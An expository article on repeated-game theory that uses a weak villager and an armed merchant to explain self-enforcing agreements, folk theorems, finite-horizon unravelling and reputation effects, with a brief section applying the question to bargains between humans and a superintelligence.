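# Repeated-game cooperation when the weaker party cannot punish defection

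## The problem of a bargain that one side cannot enforce

In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, a repeated game models parties who deal with one another again and again. Economists, political scientists and biologists use repeated games to explain cooperation where no authority compels it. The usual explanation is that a party that cheats loses more later than it gains today, because its partner retaliates or stops cooperating. In the textbook examples, both sides can do this about equally well. Cooperation is harder to explain when one side is so much weaker that it cannot hurt a cheat and can only refuse to go on dealing.

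Suppose a villager gathers resin, and a well-armed merchant comes upriver once a season to buy it. The villager hands over the resin first, and the merchant then either pays or sails off without paying. No court is within reach, and the villager would lose any fight. If the merchant doesn't pay, the villager can respond only by having no resin ready next season.

Many bargains do not rely on a court for enforcement. *Contracts Without Government* gives the example of a restaurant meal that falls short of the menu. Hardly any diner would sue over it, but the restaurant still has a reason to cook well because the diner can eat elsewhere next time. The economist Lester Telser called such an arrangement a self-enforcing agreement. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) wrote that each party stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what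 it expects from continuing. In a chapter of the same title, Telser (1987) wrote that a party that discovers a violation has no recourse except to end the agreement. No outsider rules on whether a violation took place, or on whether it was deliberate or accidental.

*Anarchy, Order, and the Law* connects the theory of repeated games with field studies that found order without courts among diamond dealers, neighbours and people who share a common resource. But diamond dealers and neighbours tend to be rough equals, and it is not obvious how much of the mechanism applies to the villager and the merchant, who are not.

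### One round of the game

The villager is in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand over something of value and the other then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. Abusing it is defection, or cheating. Each outcome is usually written as a pair of numbers, (weak, strong), showing how much each side values it.

| What happens | Weak side | Strong side |
|---|---|---|
| The weak side does not trade | 0 | 0 |
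| The weak side trades and the strong side honours the deal | 3 | 3 |
| The weak side trades and the strong side abuses its trust | -1 | 5 |

If the two meet only once, we can solve the game by starting with the last move. A merchant with the resin already on board gets 3 by paying and 5 by leaving without paying, so he leaves. The villager can foresee this. Trading would bring her -1 and staying at home brings 0, so she stays at home. Both end up with 0 when both could have had 3. The merchant's strength does not help him here. He would gladly promise to pay, but in a single round the villager has no reason to believe him.

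The game closely resembles one that the economist David Kreps used to explain why firms care about their names. Notes (2016) on Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) give the payoffs, with the buyer's payoff first, as (0, 0) for no trust, (1, 1) for trust honoured and (-1, 2) for trust abused. In a single round of this game, too, the buyer does not trust.

### Many rounds

When the same players play a game repeatedly, the game played in each round is called the stage game. In the standard set-up, which *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016) describes, players see everything that anyone did in earlier rounds. They weigh future payoffs by a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round later counts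 as 2.43. A low δ can describe an impatient player or a patient one who doubts that there will be a next round.

Now let the villager adopt a simple rule: trade every season until the merchant cheats, and never again after that. A merchant who always pays gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A merchant who cheats gets 5 once and then nothing. Paying is the better course when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, that is, when δ ≥ 0.4.

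When the discount factor δ is 0.9, honest dealing is worth 30 to the merchant and cheating is worth 5. When δ is 0.3, honest dealing is worth only about 4.3, so the merchant cheats.

The threshold of 0.4 is the merchant's gain from cheating once (5 − 3) divided by the difference between his cheating payoff and his payoff in each round after the villager stops trading (5 − 0). In Kreps's version the same ratio is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), so the seller needs a δ of at least one half. The villager can influence the merchant only through his payoff after she stops trading. If that payoff rises, the merchant needs more patience to stay honest.

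Even in this favourable setting, repetition makes honest trade possible but not certain. A villager who expects every merchant to cheat is also behaving sensibly if she never trades, and the notes on Kreps describe the trusting outcome as the most fragile one. The argument also fails if both sides know which season will be the last. The merchant will cheat in that season, so the villager will not trade in it. The merchant then has nothing to lose by cheating in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first.

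### Inflicting harm and withdrawing a benefit

In this literature, "punishment" can mean either inflicting a harm, such as a fine or a raid, or withdrawing, which means refusing further trade or cooperation. Inflicting a harm can leave the cheat worse off than if the two had never met, whereas withdrawal can only take away what the cheat was getting from the relationship. In the running game, withdrawal reduces the merchant's payoff from 3 a round to 0. It cannot reduce his payoff further, so 0 is also his minmax value, the lowest payoff to which others can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

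If the villagers could do damage as well as refuse to trade, say by blocking the river, a merchant who cheated might get -4 a round from then on. Facing that threat, he would pay his bills at any δ above about 0.22, whereas refusal to trade alone requires 0.4. A merchant with a δ of 0.3 would therefore cheat only villagers who cannot block the river.

Fines and withdrawal also differ in a way that probably matters more. A fine of a given size hurts whether or not the offender values trading with whoever imposes it, while withdrawal hurts only as much as the offender valued the trade. A weak party that cannot do harm therefore depends on being useful in a way that the stronger party cannot replace.

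### Three situations in which a party "cannot punish"

People who say the weak side cannot punish may mean any of three situations, and the prospects for a bargain differ a good deal between them.

In the mildest case, the weaker side cannot harm the stronger side, but the stronger side would be worse off without the trade. The villager in the table is in this position, and a sufficiently patient merchant deals honestly with her. She is unable to punish him in the narrow sense that she cannot injure him, but describing her that way misleadingly suggests that he will cheat her.

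The strong side may, however, lose nothing from the withdrawal if it can seize what it wants. Suppose the merchant's crew can land and strip the trees themselves. The strong side's seizure value is what it can take by force each round, whether or not the weak side trades. If that is 1 a round, the merchant needs a δ of 0.5 to stay honest; if it is 2, he needs about 0.67. At 3, he does as well by force as by honest trade, so cheating loses him nothing in later rounds and no amount of patience will keep him honest. The seizure value depends heavily on the good being traded. A crew can carry off resin that is already in jars, but next season's resin exists only if somebody taps the trees.

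Even without using force, the strong side may be unharmed by the weak side's withdrawal if it can get the same thing from someone else. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, analysed a small country that borrows abroad from lenders who have no legal hold over it and can only refuse to lend again. The country values loans mainly because they let it keep up its spending in bad years. But if it defaults, it can use the money it would have repaid to buy insurance, paying in advance, from foreign investors who have no reason to care about its record because they already hold its cash. Bulow and Rogoff proved that any arrangement resting on reputation alone eventually reaches a point where this is the better deal for the country, so lenders who understand this never lend. If changing to new financial partners is costly, reputation can support debt no larger than that cost. The result assumes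 that the country can hold assets abroad and that default damages only its borrowing. If default would also set off a trade war, some lending can survive, though Bulow and Rogoff point out that it then rests on fear of the trade war.

The philosopher David Hume described the extreme case in the eighteenth century. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make humans feel their resentment. He thought humans ought to treat them gently, but "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. Zagorac's *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* calls the passage controversial and connects it with Hume's view that justice presupposes a rough equality of power. The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Hume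 on Resentment* that the creatures can obey and can give up their possessions, so they have dealings of a kind with their masters without being parties to the conventions that create rights. Her reading matters for the villager because a creature that can obey can in principle also stop obeying, and if its masters would miss the work, its resentment does affect them. Hume's conclusion applies to creatures whose refusal nobody would notice, and someone who would lose a fight is not necessarily in that position.

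In the remaining situation, withdrawal would hurt the strong side, but it would hurt the weak side more than the cheating does. Suppose the merchant also brings the only salt that reaches the village, so that a season without trade is worth -4 to the villager instead of 0. A season in which she goes unpaid is still worth -1. If she expects the merchant to keep cheating whatever she does, she is better off handing over the resin every year for nothing. A merchant who knows this can cheat every year without risking the large loss he would suffer if she stopped trading. A strong party can also create this situation on purpose, for instance by burning villages that refuse to trade.

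Two games in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) show that whether a party will carry out a threat to withdraw depends heavily on what it would lose by doing so. In one, a buyer permanently stops buying after a seller passes off poor goods. The buyer gets 0 from staying away and -1 from buying poor goods, so the buyer loses nothing by carrying out the threat. In the other, a helper withholds help to get someone to work. She gets 1 a round while she holds out. If she relents, she gets 2 at once, but the other player then stops working and she gets 0 in every later round. Holding out is worthwhile for her only if her own δ is at least one half. So the weak side's patience can matter as well as the strong side's, and a villager who has to eat this month may have little patience.

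### The question about a superintelligence

Such lopsided bargains are of interest partly because humans may one day make one with a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Humans might have no means of punishing it for breaking an agreement. It might still find keeping its agreements worthwhile if it would lose enough when people stopped working and trading with it, but people might not actually stop. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) treats the power to impose sanctions, the option of fleeing to a rival system and the ability to withhold future output as separate sources of restraint, so people could lose the first and still have the others.

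Game theory, experiments and biology all bear on these questions, though not equally. Game theorists can work out exactly how patient the strong side must be and when a threat to withdraw is believable, but they have to assume the payoffs, and for a superintelligence the payoffs are most of what is in dispute. Experimenters can set the payoffs, take away one player's means of retaliation and watch what people do, but their subjects play for modest sums against other humans, which limits how far the results generalize. Biologists study partnerships between species of very unequal power. Neither partner makes promises or plans ahead, so biologists can find out whether cooperation survives on its benefits alone.

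Historical cases have higher stakes and are less controlled. Medieval merchants traded under rulers who could confiscate their goods, and sometimes responded with a collective boycott. Weaker peoples dealt with raiders and expanding states, and some of those dealings ended in conquest, so they are a useful check on the cases where trade lasted. Foreign investors put capital into countries whose governments could later seize it, and there is a long record of what those governments did after the money was invested. In all of these cases the stronger party was human and needed things that other humans made. No past case settles how much a superintelligence would need from people, so that question has to be argued from costs and substitutes.

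## What the folk theorem requires of a punisher

When the villager permanently stops trading with a merchant who has cheated her, she is using the simplest case of the folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. In a game with no fixed end, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minmax value. An outcome is feasible if the players can reach it through some combination of their actions or by alternating between several combinations. Strength affects which outcomes they can sustain only through the minmax values.

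A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to. He can get at least that much in every round by choosing his best reply to what they are doing, so no equilibrium can give him less on average. The merchant's minmax value is 0, and so is the villager's, because he cannot make her trade.

Punishers sometimes have to randomise to push a player down this far. Manea gives the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A punisher who always shows heads loses every time to an opponent who expects it. Tossing the coin instead holds the opponent to an average payoff of 0.

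### Threats that cost nothing to carry out

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is a weak test of a threat, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. A Nash equilibrium can therefore include a player who deters cheating by threatening a punishment that would ruin both sides. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter because it requires every threat to be in the threatener's interest to carry out if the other player cheats.

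Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a threat that meets this standard. For any equilibrium of the stage game and any feasible outcome that everyone prefers to it, the players keep to the preferred outcome until somebody deviates, then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. Nobody has a reason to deviate during the punishment, because each player is already making a best reply to the others in every round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibrium, though his strategies also meet the stricter standard.

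Friedman's threat is only as severe as the worst one-round equilibrium. In many games the players could do much worse to each other, but not in the running game, where the only one-round equilibrium outcome is that the villager stays at home. This gives both sides their minmax value of 0, so refusing to trade is both the harshest punishment available and the easiest to believe. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) treats games with this property as the trivial case, in which requiring threats to be believable does not shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. A separate objection to threats of this kind is that the two sides might agree to call the punishment off, which subgame perfection does not rule out.

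### Threats that hurt the punisher

The harder problem is getting players to carry out a punishment they would rather not inflict. In earlier proofs, players punish the cheat, anyone who fails to punish the cheat, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein showed that this works if players do not discount the future at all. Fudenberg and Maskin found a game in which it fails as soon as they do. In each round of punishment in their example, the cheat gets 0 but the punisher loses 2, so the punisher must be threatened with a longer punishment than the cheat faced, and whoever inflicts that one must be threatened with a longer one still. Because players discount distant rounds, extending an already long punishment makes it only slightly worse, and eventually no punishment is long enough to make the threat work.

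In the two-player solution, if either player deviates, each holds the other to their minmax value for a short, fixed number of rounds, and then both return to cooperating. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. A player accepts lower payoffs while punishing because that is the quickest way back to the deal.

Suppose the villagers can block the river. A blockade still leaves the merchant at -4 for the season, but now it also leaves the villager at -2, because she has to stand guard instead of working. She would not keep it up forever, because she could go home and get 0. But she might do it for one season if trade resumes in the next. She would lose 2 now and gain 3 every season after that, which is worthwhile if her δ is at least 0.4. Delaying the blockade would only delay the trade that follows. Over two seasons, the merchant gets 3 + 3δ if he is honest and 5 − 4δ if he cheats,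 so he pays if his δ is above about 0.29.

The blockade can deter a less patient merchant than refusal can, but the villager has to be fairly patient herself to use it. Refusing to trade by staying at home requires no patience from her in the repeated game, because it is already her best reply to a merchant who is going to cheat.

### Three or more players

With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition. Fudenberg and Maskin show why with a game in which all three players always receive the same payoff. The game can represent three traders who each choose between two markets. Each earns 1 if all three choose the same market and 0 otherwise. Two traders can hold the third to 0 by going to different markets, so everyone's minmax value is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the traders an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

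The traders cannot hurt one of their number without hurting themselves equally. Each trader chooses one of the two markets with probability at least ½, so at least two of them must favour the same market. The third can join them there and expect at least ½ × ½ = ¼ today. Let w be the worst equilibrium payoff. In the first round of that equilibrium, some trader can expect at least ¼ immediately and at least w afterwards. Deviating is unprofitable for that trader only if w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, so w ≥ ¼.

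Fudenberg and Maskin ruled such games out by assuming full dimensionality. Roughly, this means that the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that the others can reward one player without also rewarding another. Their proof can then include a third phase, after the cheat has been punished, in which everyone else receives a small permanent bonus. A punisher who shirks loses the bonus. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, which extended the theorem to networks in 2025, relies on the same kind of bonus. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found that it is enough to assume the weaker condition that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that rank every gamble over outcomes in the same order.

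A single villager facing a single merchant doesn't need the extra condition, because the two-player theorem holds without it. The condition becomes relevant when the weaker side is a group, because villagers whose payoffs rise and fall exactly together cannot reward those who kept up a boycott without equally rewarding those who broke it.

### How much refusal can enforce

Let the merchant get c each season from an honest deal, d in the season when he cheats, and p in every season after the villager stops trading. Honesty is worth c/(1 − δ) to him, and cheating is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

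δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The running game's threshold of 0.4 is one case of this. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, works through a game with payoffs of 7 for cooperation, 8 for cheating and 0 in the aftermath, and the same formula gives his threshold of 0.125. The formula does not include the villager's ability to do harm, so even a party who cannot do any can enforce a deal if the other side is patient enough and gets little once that party walks away.

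If the merchant has a seizure value of r, his payoff after she withdraws is r instead of 0, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 2/(5 − r).

Once r reaches 3, no discount factor δ below 1 satisfies the condition. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) applies the same logic to parties who can veto a proposal that keeps coming back unchanged. If a party gets more from vetoing the proposal than from accepting it, no repeated-game strategy will keep that party accepting it forever.

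We can also write the condition as (3 − r) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2. The right side is what the merchant gains by cheating today. The left side is what he loses each season after she withdraws, multiplied by the weight he puts on all future seasons together. At a δ of 0.9 that weight is 9, so a loss of about 0.22 a season is enough to keep him honest. At 0.99 it is 99, and a loss of about 0.02 is enough. If he loses nothing when she withdraws, the condition fails however patient he is.

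The villager's power to punish is therefore the gap between what the deal gives the merchant and what he can get without her consent. She can widen this gap without being able to hurt anyone, for example by planting her trees where a landing party would need weeks to find them, which lowers r. The gap closes if another village sells him the same resin, because that raises p.

### Deals that last and deals that are fair

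The villager can also widen the gap by asking for less. The payoffs in the running game are consistent with a payment that costs the merchant 2 and is worth 4 to her. If he pays only a fraction x of it, he gets 5 − 2x and she gets 4x − 1. He then gains less by cheating and loses more if she withdraws, so the threshold falls to 2x/(5 − r).

| Seizure value r | Lowest δ for full payment (each gets 3) | Lowest δ for half payment (she gets 1, he gets 4) |
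|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | none below 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | none below 1 | none below 1 |

At r = 3, the even deal is impossible, but the villager can still get a reliable merchant by giving up two thirds of her gain. Deals are easiest to sustain when they favour the party who might break them, which people often overlook when they argue that a strong party will keep its bargains.

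The folk theorem allows deals far more lopsided than half payment. Without any seizure, a merchant who pays 30 per cent of the bill gets 4.4 a season and leaves the villager 0.2, just above her minmax value. He keeps to that arrangement at any δ above 0.12, and she accepts it because she would otherwise get nothing.

Force widens the range further. If raids bring the merchant 2 a season and leave the villager at -0.5, her minmax value falls from 0 to -0.5, because staying at home no longer protects her. He can now pay a fifth of the bill, which gives him 4.6 and her -0.2, and she will still hand over the resin to avoid the raids. He keeps this bargain, but she is paying tribute and would have been better off if he had never found the river.

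The theorem does not show which of these deals is likely. Economists usually choose among them by adding a further assumption, such as a theory of bargaining or a convention the parties already share.

### A known last round

Everything so far assumes that there is always some chance of another season. If both sides can foresee a last season, the villager's trade with the merchant unravels, and the same happens in any stage game with only one equilibrium. The players can only play that equilibrium in the last round, so nobody can use that round to reward or punish earlier behavior. The same is then true of the round before it, and so on back to the first, however many rounds there are.

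The key factor is that the players know when the game will end. Rasmusen contrasts a game that lasts exactly eight rounds with one that lasts eight on average because it may stop after any round. After seven rounds, the players have one round left in the first game but can expect eight more in the second if it is still going. An otherwise perfectly patient merchant who, after each voyage, has a one-in-eight chance of never coming back has a δ of 0.875, well above 0.4.

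Cooperation can survive a known ending if the stage game has several equilibria. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a sufficiently long finite game then allows about the same average payoffs as an endless one. Suppose the merchant returns once more for a fair after his last season of buying resin. If both sides go to the upper landing, the fair is worth 4 to each. If both go to the lower landing, it is worth 1 to each, and anyone who turns up alone gets nothing. Both landings are equilibria because neither side gains by going to a different landing from the other. The villager can therefore plan to go to the upper landing if the merchant has always paid and to the lower one if he has not. In the last resin season, the merchant gets 3 + 4δ if he pays and 5 + δ if he does not, so he pays if δ is at least 2/3.

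Benoît and Krishna's later synthesis, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1996), treats every repeated game this way, as a run of ordinary rounds followed by an end-game. Cooperation is possible in the ordinary rounds if the end-game allows a large enough threat. Smith's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (1995) shows exactly when it does. It is enough that one player has two different equilibrium payoffs near the end and the others can use that difference to make him act in ways that give a second player different equilibrium payoffs, and so on until the chain reaches everybody. In Smith's three-player example, the second player's equilibrium payoff is fixed until the game lasts 5 rounds, and the last player's until it lasts 19. A player whom the chain never reaches gets the one-round equilibrium payoff however long the game lasts. The villager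 and the merchant are both in that position if they trade resin for a known number of seasons and have no fair.

Uncertainty about the other player can also stop the unravelling. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a small chance of facing a player who follows a fixed rule, whether or not it benefits them, is enough to support cooperation in a long finite game. The outcome it supports depends on the rule, and they showed that varying the rule can produce every outcome available in the infinitely repeated game.

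Cooperation can fail even when the game has no last round. Benoît and Krishna describe an endless prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual cheating gives each 0, and the players' discount factor, δ, slowly declines towards one half. If cheating a cooperator yields 5, cooperation needs a δ of (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. The players know that δ will eventually fall below that, so they never cooperate. If cheating yields 4, the threshold is exactly one half, δ never quite falls to it, and cooperation survives. A villager dealing with an ageing merchant faces a similar difficulty. Rasmusen points out that the theorem fails if the chance of ending climbs towards certainty, even though no round is ever known to be the last.

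### Possible behaviour and actual behaviour

Folk theorems show that an outcome is possible among patient, rational players who expect it, but they give very little reason to expect one outcome over another. Rasmusen made this point more strongly by looking at actions instead of average payoffs. Under mild conditions, if players are patient enough, *any* pattern of behaviour over any finite number of rounds occurs in some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

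In the running game, suppose both players have a δ of 0.9 and both expect the merchant to take the resin without paying for the first 13 seasons and to pay in full ever after. If either departs from this plan, they never trade again. The villager loses 1 a season for 13 seasons, but the later payments are just large enough to make up for it, which they would not be after 14 unpaid seasons. An observer who watched for the first decade would see the merchant take the resin without paying every season. The folk theorem is consistent with that record and with ten years of honest payment, so neither record could confirm or refute it.

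Another objection is that the theorem requires players to know too much. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that standard predictions depend on everyone knowing the exact discount factor, δ, so they looked for strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high δ. A folk theorem still holds if all players see each other's actions, though sometimes with higher minmax values, because punishments that require randomising have to be tuned to the exact δ. If players instead see only noisy, independent private signals of each other's actions, then in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma they just repeat the one-round equilibrium. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) is an attempt to extend the theorem to players who cannot observe each other perfectly. The villager avoids both problems because she can see whether she has been paid,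 and staying at home involves no randomising. She needs to know only that the merchant's δ is above 0.4.

The theory is more definite about what cannot happen than about what will. No equilibrium gives a player less than the minmax value, and no merchant who can seize 3 will keep paying for resin on terms that bring him 3. Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma fit this fairly well. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007) found that subjects cooperated less with experience where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but did not always cooperate more where it could. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many such experiments and also found that cooperation was more likely where theory allowed it. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each subject can respond to cheating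 by cheating, which the villager cannot do.

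## One lasting player facing a succession of short-lived ones

Suppose the merchant now meets a different villager each season instead of the same one, and never sees any of them again. Each villager is a short-run player, who plays once and cares only about that round, while the merchant is a long-run player, who stays for every round and cares about the future. A shop on a tourist street has much the same relationship with its customers.

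Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, worked out how the folk theorem changes when some players are short-run. Their model adds the restriction that in every round, a short-run player makes a best reply to what she expects the others to do in that round, because she does not care about later rounds.

### Refusal without any wish to punish

A villager who will never come back can still impose the villagers' only sanction, which is to stay at home. She has no reason to teach the merchant a lesson, but if she expects him to cheat her, staying at home is her best reply anyway. The merchant still loses the trade, so he needs a δ of 0.4 to stay honest, as he did with a single villager.

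Short-run players will not, however, carry out punishments that lower their own payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which the short-run player could hold the long-run player's payoff to -2, but only by choosing an action that is worse for her than another, whatever he does. No short-run player would choose it, so in equilibrium his payoff cannot fall below 0. The villagers' river blockade fails for the same reason. Standing guard reduces the payoff of this season's villager by 2, and only later villagers benefit.

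The order of moves also matters. The villager hands over the resin first, so only the merchant has a chance to cheat, and he cares about the future. If the merchant had to pay first, a villager who would never see him again would keep both the money and the resin.

This assumes that each villager knows how the merchant treated the earlier ones. If she does not, his conduct this season cannot affect next season's trade, so he cheats whoever trades with him and everybody stays at home. Separate traders therefore need some way to share information, and they must also take past cheating as a sign of future cheating. In this game that belief can be self-fulfilling, because once nobody intends to trade with the merchant again, he has no reason to treat anyone who still comes well.

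### Why cheating some of the time does not pay

A villager does not have to be sure of payment. If the merchant pays with probability p, she can expect 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, so she is willing to trade when p is at least 1/4. A merchant who paid only a quarter of the time would average

¼ × 3 + ¾ × 5 = 4.5,

while the villagers would average 0.

He could get this if the villagers could check how he randomises. Suppose that, after taking the resin, he draws one of four stones in front of the whole village and pays only if he draws the white one. If he draws it and doesn't pay, everyone knows he has broken the rule, and trade ends. Paying after drawing the white stone earns him 3 now and an average of 4.5 in each later season, while refusing earns him 5 now and nothing afterwards. He keeps to the rule if his δ is at least about 0.31.

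If the villagers see only whether he paid, his average cannot exceed 3 in any equilibrium, however patient he is. Let V be the highest average he can get. Villagers trade only if he pays with probability at least 1/4, so paying must be one of the actions he is willing to take. His overall payoff must then equal what he gets by paying, which is 3 this season and at most V on average afterwards. This season has a weight of 1 − δ and the rest of the game a weight of δ, so

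V ≤ 3(1 − δ) + δV, which means V ≤ 3.

Starting with a season of no trade doesn't help him, because that season brings him 0.

His average payoff is limited by what it takes to keep him willing either to pay or to steal. If villagers treated him the same way after a theft as after a payment, he would always steal, so they have to treat him worse after a theft, by just enough to cancel his gain. With a δ of 0.9, they could hold a public lottery after each theft and stay at home the following season with probability 0.74. The theft gains him 2 today but lowers his expected payoff next season by 2.2, which is worth 2 today. He therefore averages 3 whether he steals or not, while the villagers average 0 if he pays a quarter of the time and 3 if he always pays.

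Fudenberg and colleagues found a similar gap in their example, where the long-run player can get 3 if others can observe the randomising but only 2 if they cannot. The gap persists at every δ below 1. It disappears if the long-run player does not discount at all, because punishments can then take up too small a share of the rounds to lower his average payoff.

### A small chance of an unusual merchant

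In these calculations, everyone knows what the merchant wants. The results change a good deal if the villagers think he might be a commitment type, a player who follows one fixed strategy, such as always honouring trust. In this literature, a player's reputation is what others believe about his type.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten posed about a chain store. A monopolist faces a fixed number of possible rivals, one after another. Each decides whether to enter the market, and if one enters, the monopolist either starts a price war or gives way. A price war costs the monopolist 1 and giving way costs nothing, so it will not fight the last rival, and its threat to fight the earlier ones unravels just as the resin trade does when both sides know the last season. In theory, every rival enters and the monopolist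 always gives way. But if the monopolist has just fought the first hundred rivals, the theory has been wrong a hundred times in a row, and Wolitzky (2024) asks in the lecture slides *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* what the next rival should do.

Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the monopolist benefits from price wars. An ordinary monopolist will then fight any early rival who enters, because giving way would reveal that it is ordinary and bring in all the others. Rivals foresee this and stay out. In one example, the chance that the monopolist benefits from price wars is 1 in 10, and a rival who enters gains ½ if the monopolist gives way and loses ½ if it fights. Nobody enters until three rivals are left, whether the game began with ten or ten thousand. A companion article by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studies the same effect in models with more institutional detail.

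The same construction can sustain the resin trade even when everyone knows which season will be the last. Suppose the merchant does not discount, and the villagers think there is 1 chance in 100 that he is honest by nature and always pays. In the last season an ordinary merchant will cheat, so a villager trades only if she puts the chance of an honest one at 1/4 or more. With two seasons left, 1/16 is enough, because an ordinary merchant then pays just often enough that a payment raises the next villager's estimate to 1/4, which makes payment likely enough for the present villager to trade. With n seasons left, the threshold is (1/4)ⁿ. A chance of 1 in 100 is above the threshold with four seasons left (1/256) but below it with three left (1/64), so the ordinary merchant pays reliably until four seasons remain, when he begins to cheat some of the time.

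Kreps and Wilson had to solve for the whole equilibrium, and their result depends on the particular type they added. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a more general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. The long-run player's Stackelberg payoff is the most he could get by publicly committing to a single action. If the short-lived players see any chance, however small, that he is a type who always takes the action that would earn him this payoff, then a patient enough long-run player gets close to his Stackelberg payoff, or more, in every Nash equilibrium.

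Wolitzky gives a short proof that counts how often the villagers can be surprised. A version of the resin trade illustrates it. The merchant must load his payment before he sails, and every villager can see afterwards whether it was on board, even if nobody traded with him. The villagers initially put the chance that he is the honest type, who always brings payment, at 1 per cent, and he does in fact bring it every time. A villager who refuses to trade must have thought the chance of payment was no more than 1/4. When she sees the payment on board, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies her estimate that he is honest by at least 4. The villagers' estimate can rise from 1 per cent to 4, then 16, then 64, but a fourth such increase would take it above 100 per cent, so at most three villagers ever refuse.

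At worst they are the first three, which leaves the merchant with an average of 3δ³, or about 2.2 when δ is 0.9 and 2.9 when it is 0.99. He can guarantee this by always bringing the payment, so no equilibrium can give him less.

### Who benefits from the floor

This floor applies to the merchant's payoff. The theorem guarantees the villagers no more than the 0 they can already get by staying home.

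Fudenberg and Levine's sequel, *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), shows more clearly how one-sided the benefit can be. It covers commitments to randomise as well as to a single action. The merchant would most like to commit himself to bringing payment just over a quarter of the time. If the villagers see a small chance that he is a type who does this, a patient ordinary merchant can secure almost 4.5. The villagers then average almost nothing, but they keep trading because each trade, on its own, is just barely worth the risk. Fudenberg and colleagues also point out that, in their own example, small doubts about the long-run player's type lift him above the ceiling that applies when everyone knows his payoffs.

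In the original trust game, the merchant does not have even this guarantee, because villagers who stay at home never learn whether he would have paid. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when players do not move simultaneously, because observers may be unable to tell strategies apart. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, notes that when the customer moves first, the patient player's lowest equilibrium payoff is still 0, even with a small chance of a commitment type. A merchant with a bad name cannot improve it if nobody will deal with him. He would need to show good faith before anyone trusts him, perhaps by leaving a deposit.

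So reputation theory is weaker support for bargains with a strong party than it first appears. It explains why a strong party might want to be known for keeping its word, but the same mathematics also explains why it might want to be known for starting price wars or for paying only one bill in four.

### When every type is tempted to cheat

Commitment types are also somewhat artificial. It is hard to think of sensible motives that would make a merchant mechanically pay a quarter of his bills. Pei therefore studied a trust game in which every possible type of long-run player gains by cheating, and the short-run players are unsure only how much. Some merchants might gain a little by not paying and others a lot, but none would pay if the game were played only once.

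Pei found the highest average that each type can reach when it is very patient. Call the cost of honouring trust, as a share of what cheating brings, θ. The merchant in the running game gives up 2 out of 5 by paying, so his θ is 0.4. Let θ₁ be the lowest cost that the villagers think possible and γ the probability of payment they need before they will trade, here 1/4. The highest equilibrium payoff is the Stackelberg payoff, now allowing for commitments to randomise, multiplied by

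(1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁).

If the villagers know that θ is 0.4, the merchant can get at most 4.5 × 0.6/0.9 = 3, the same ceiling as before. If they think it might instead be 0.1, the ceiling rises to 4.5 × 0.9/0.975, or about 4.15. The ceiling doesn't depend on how likely they think the lower cost is, provided they do not rule it out. As the lowest possible cost approaches 0, the ceiling approaches 4.5.

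He reaches this payoff by cheating while villagers still think he may be a low-cost merchant, and then rebuilding his reputation. Each theft reveals something about his type, so he can't steal every time. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, low-cost merchants also cheat sometimes, so a single theft does less damage to any merchant's reputation.

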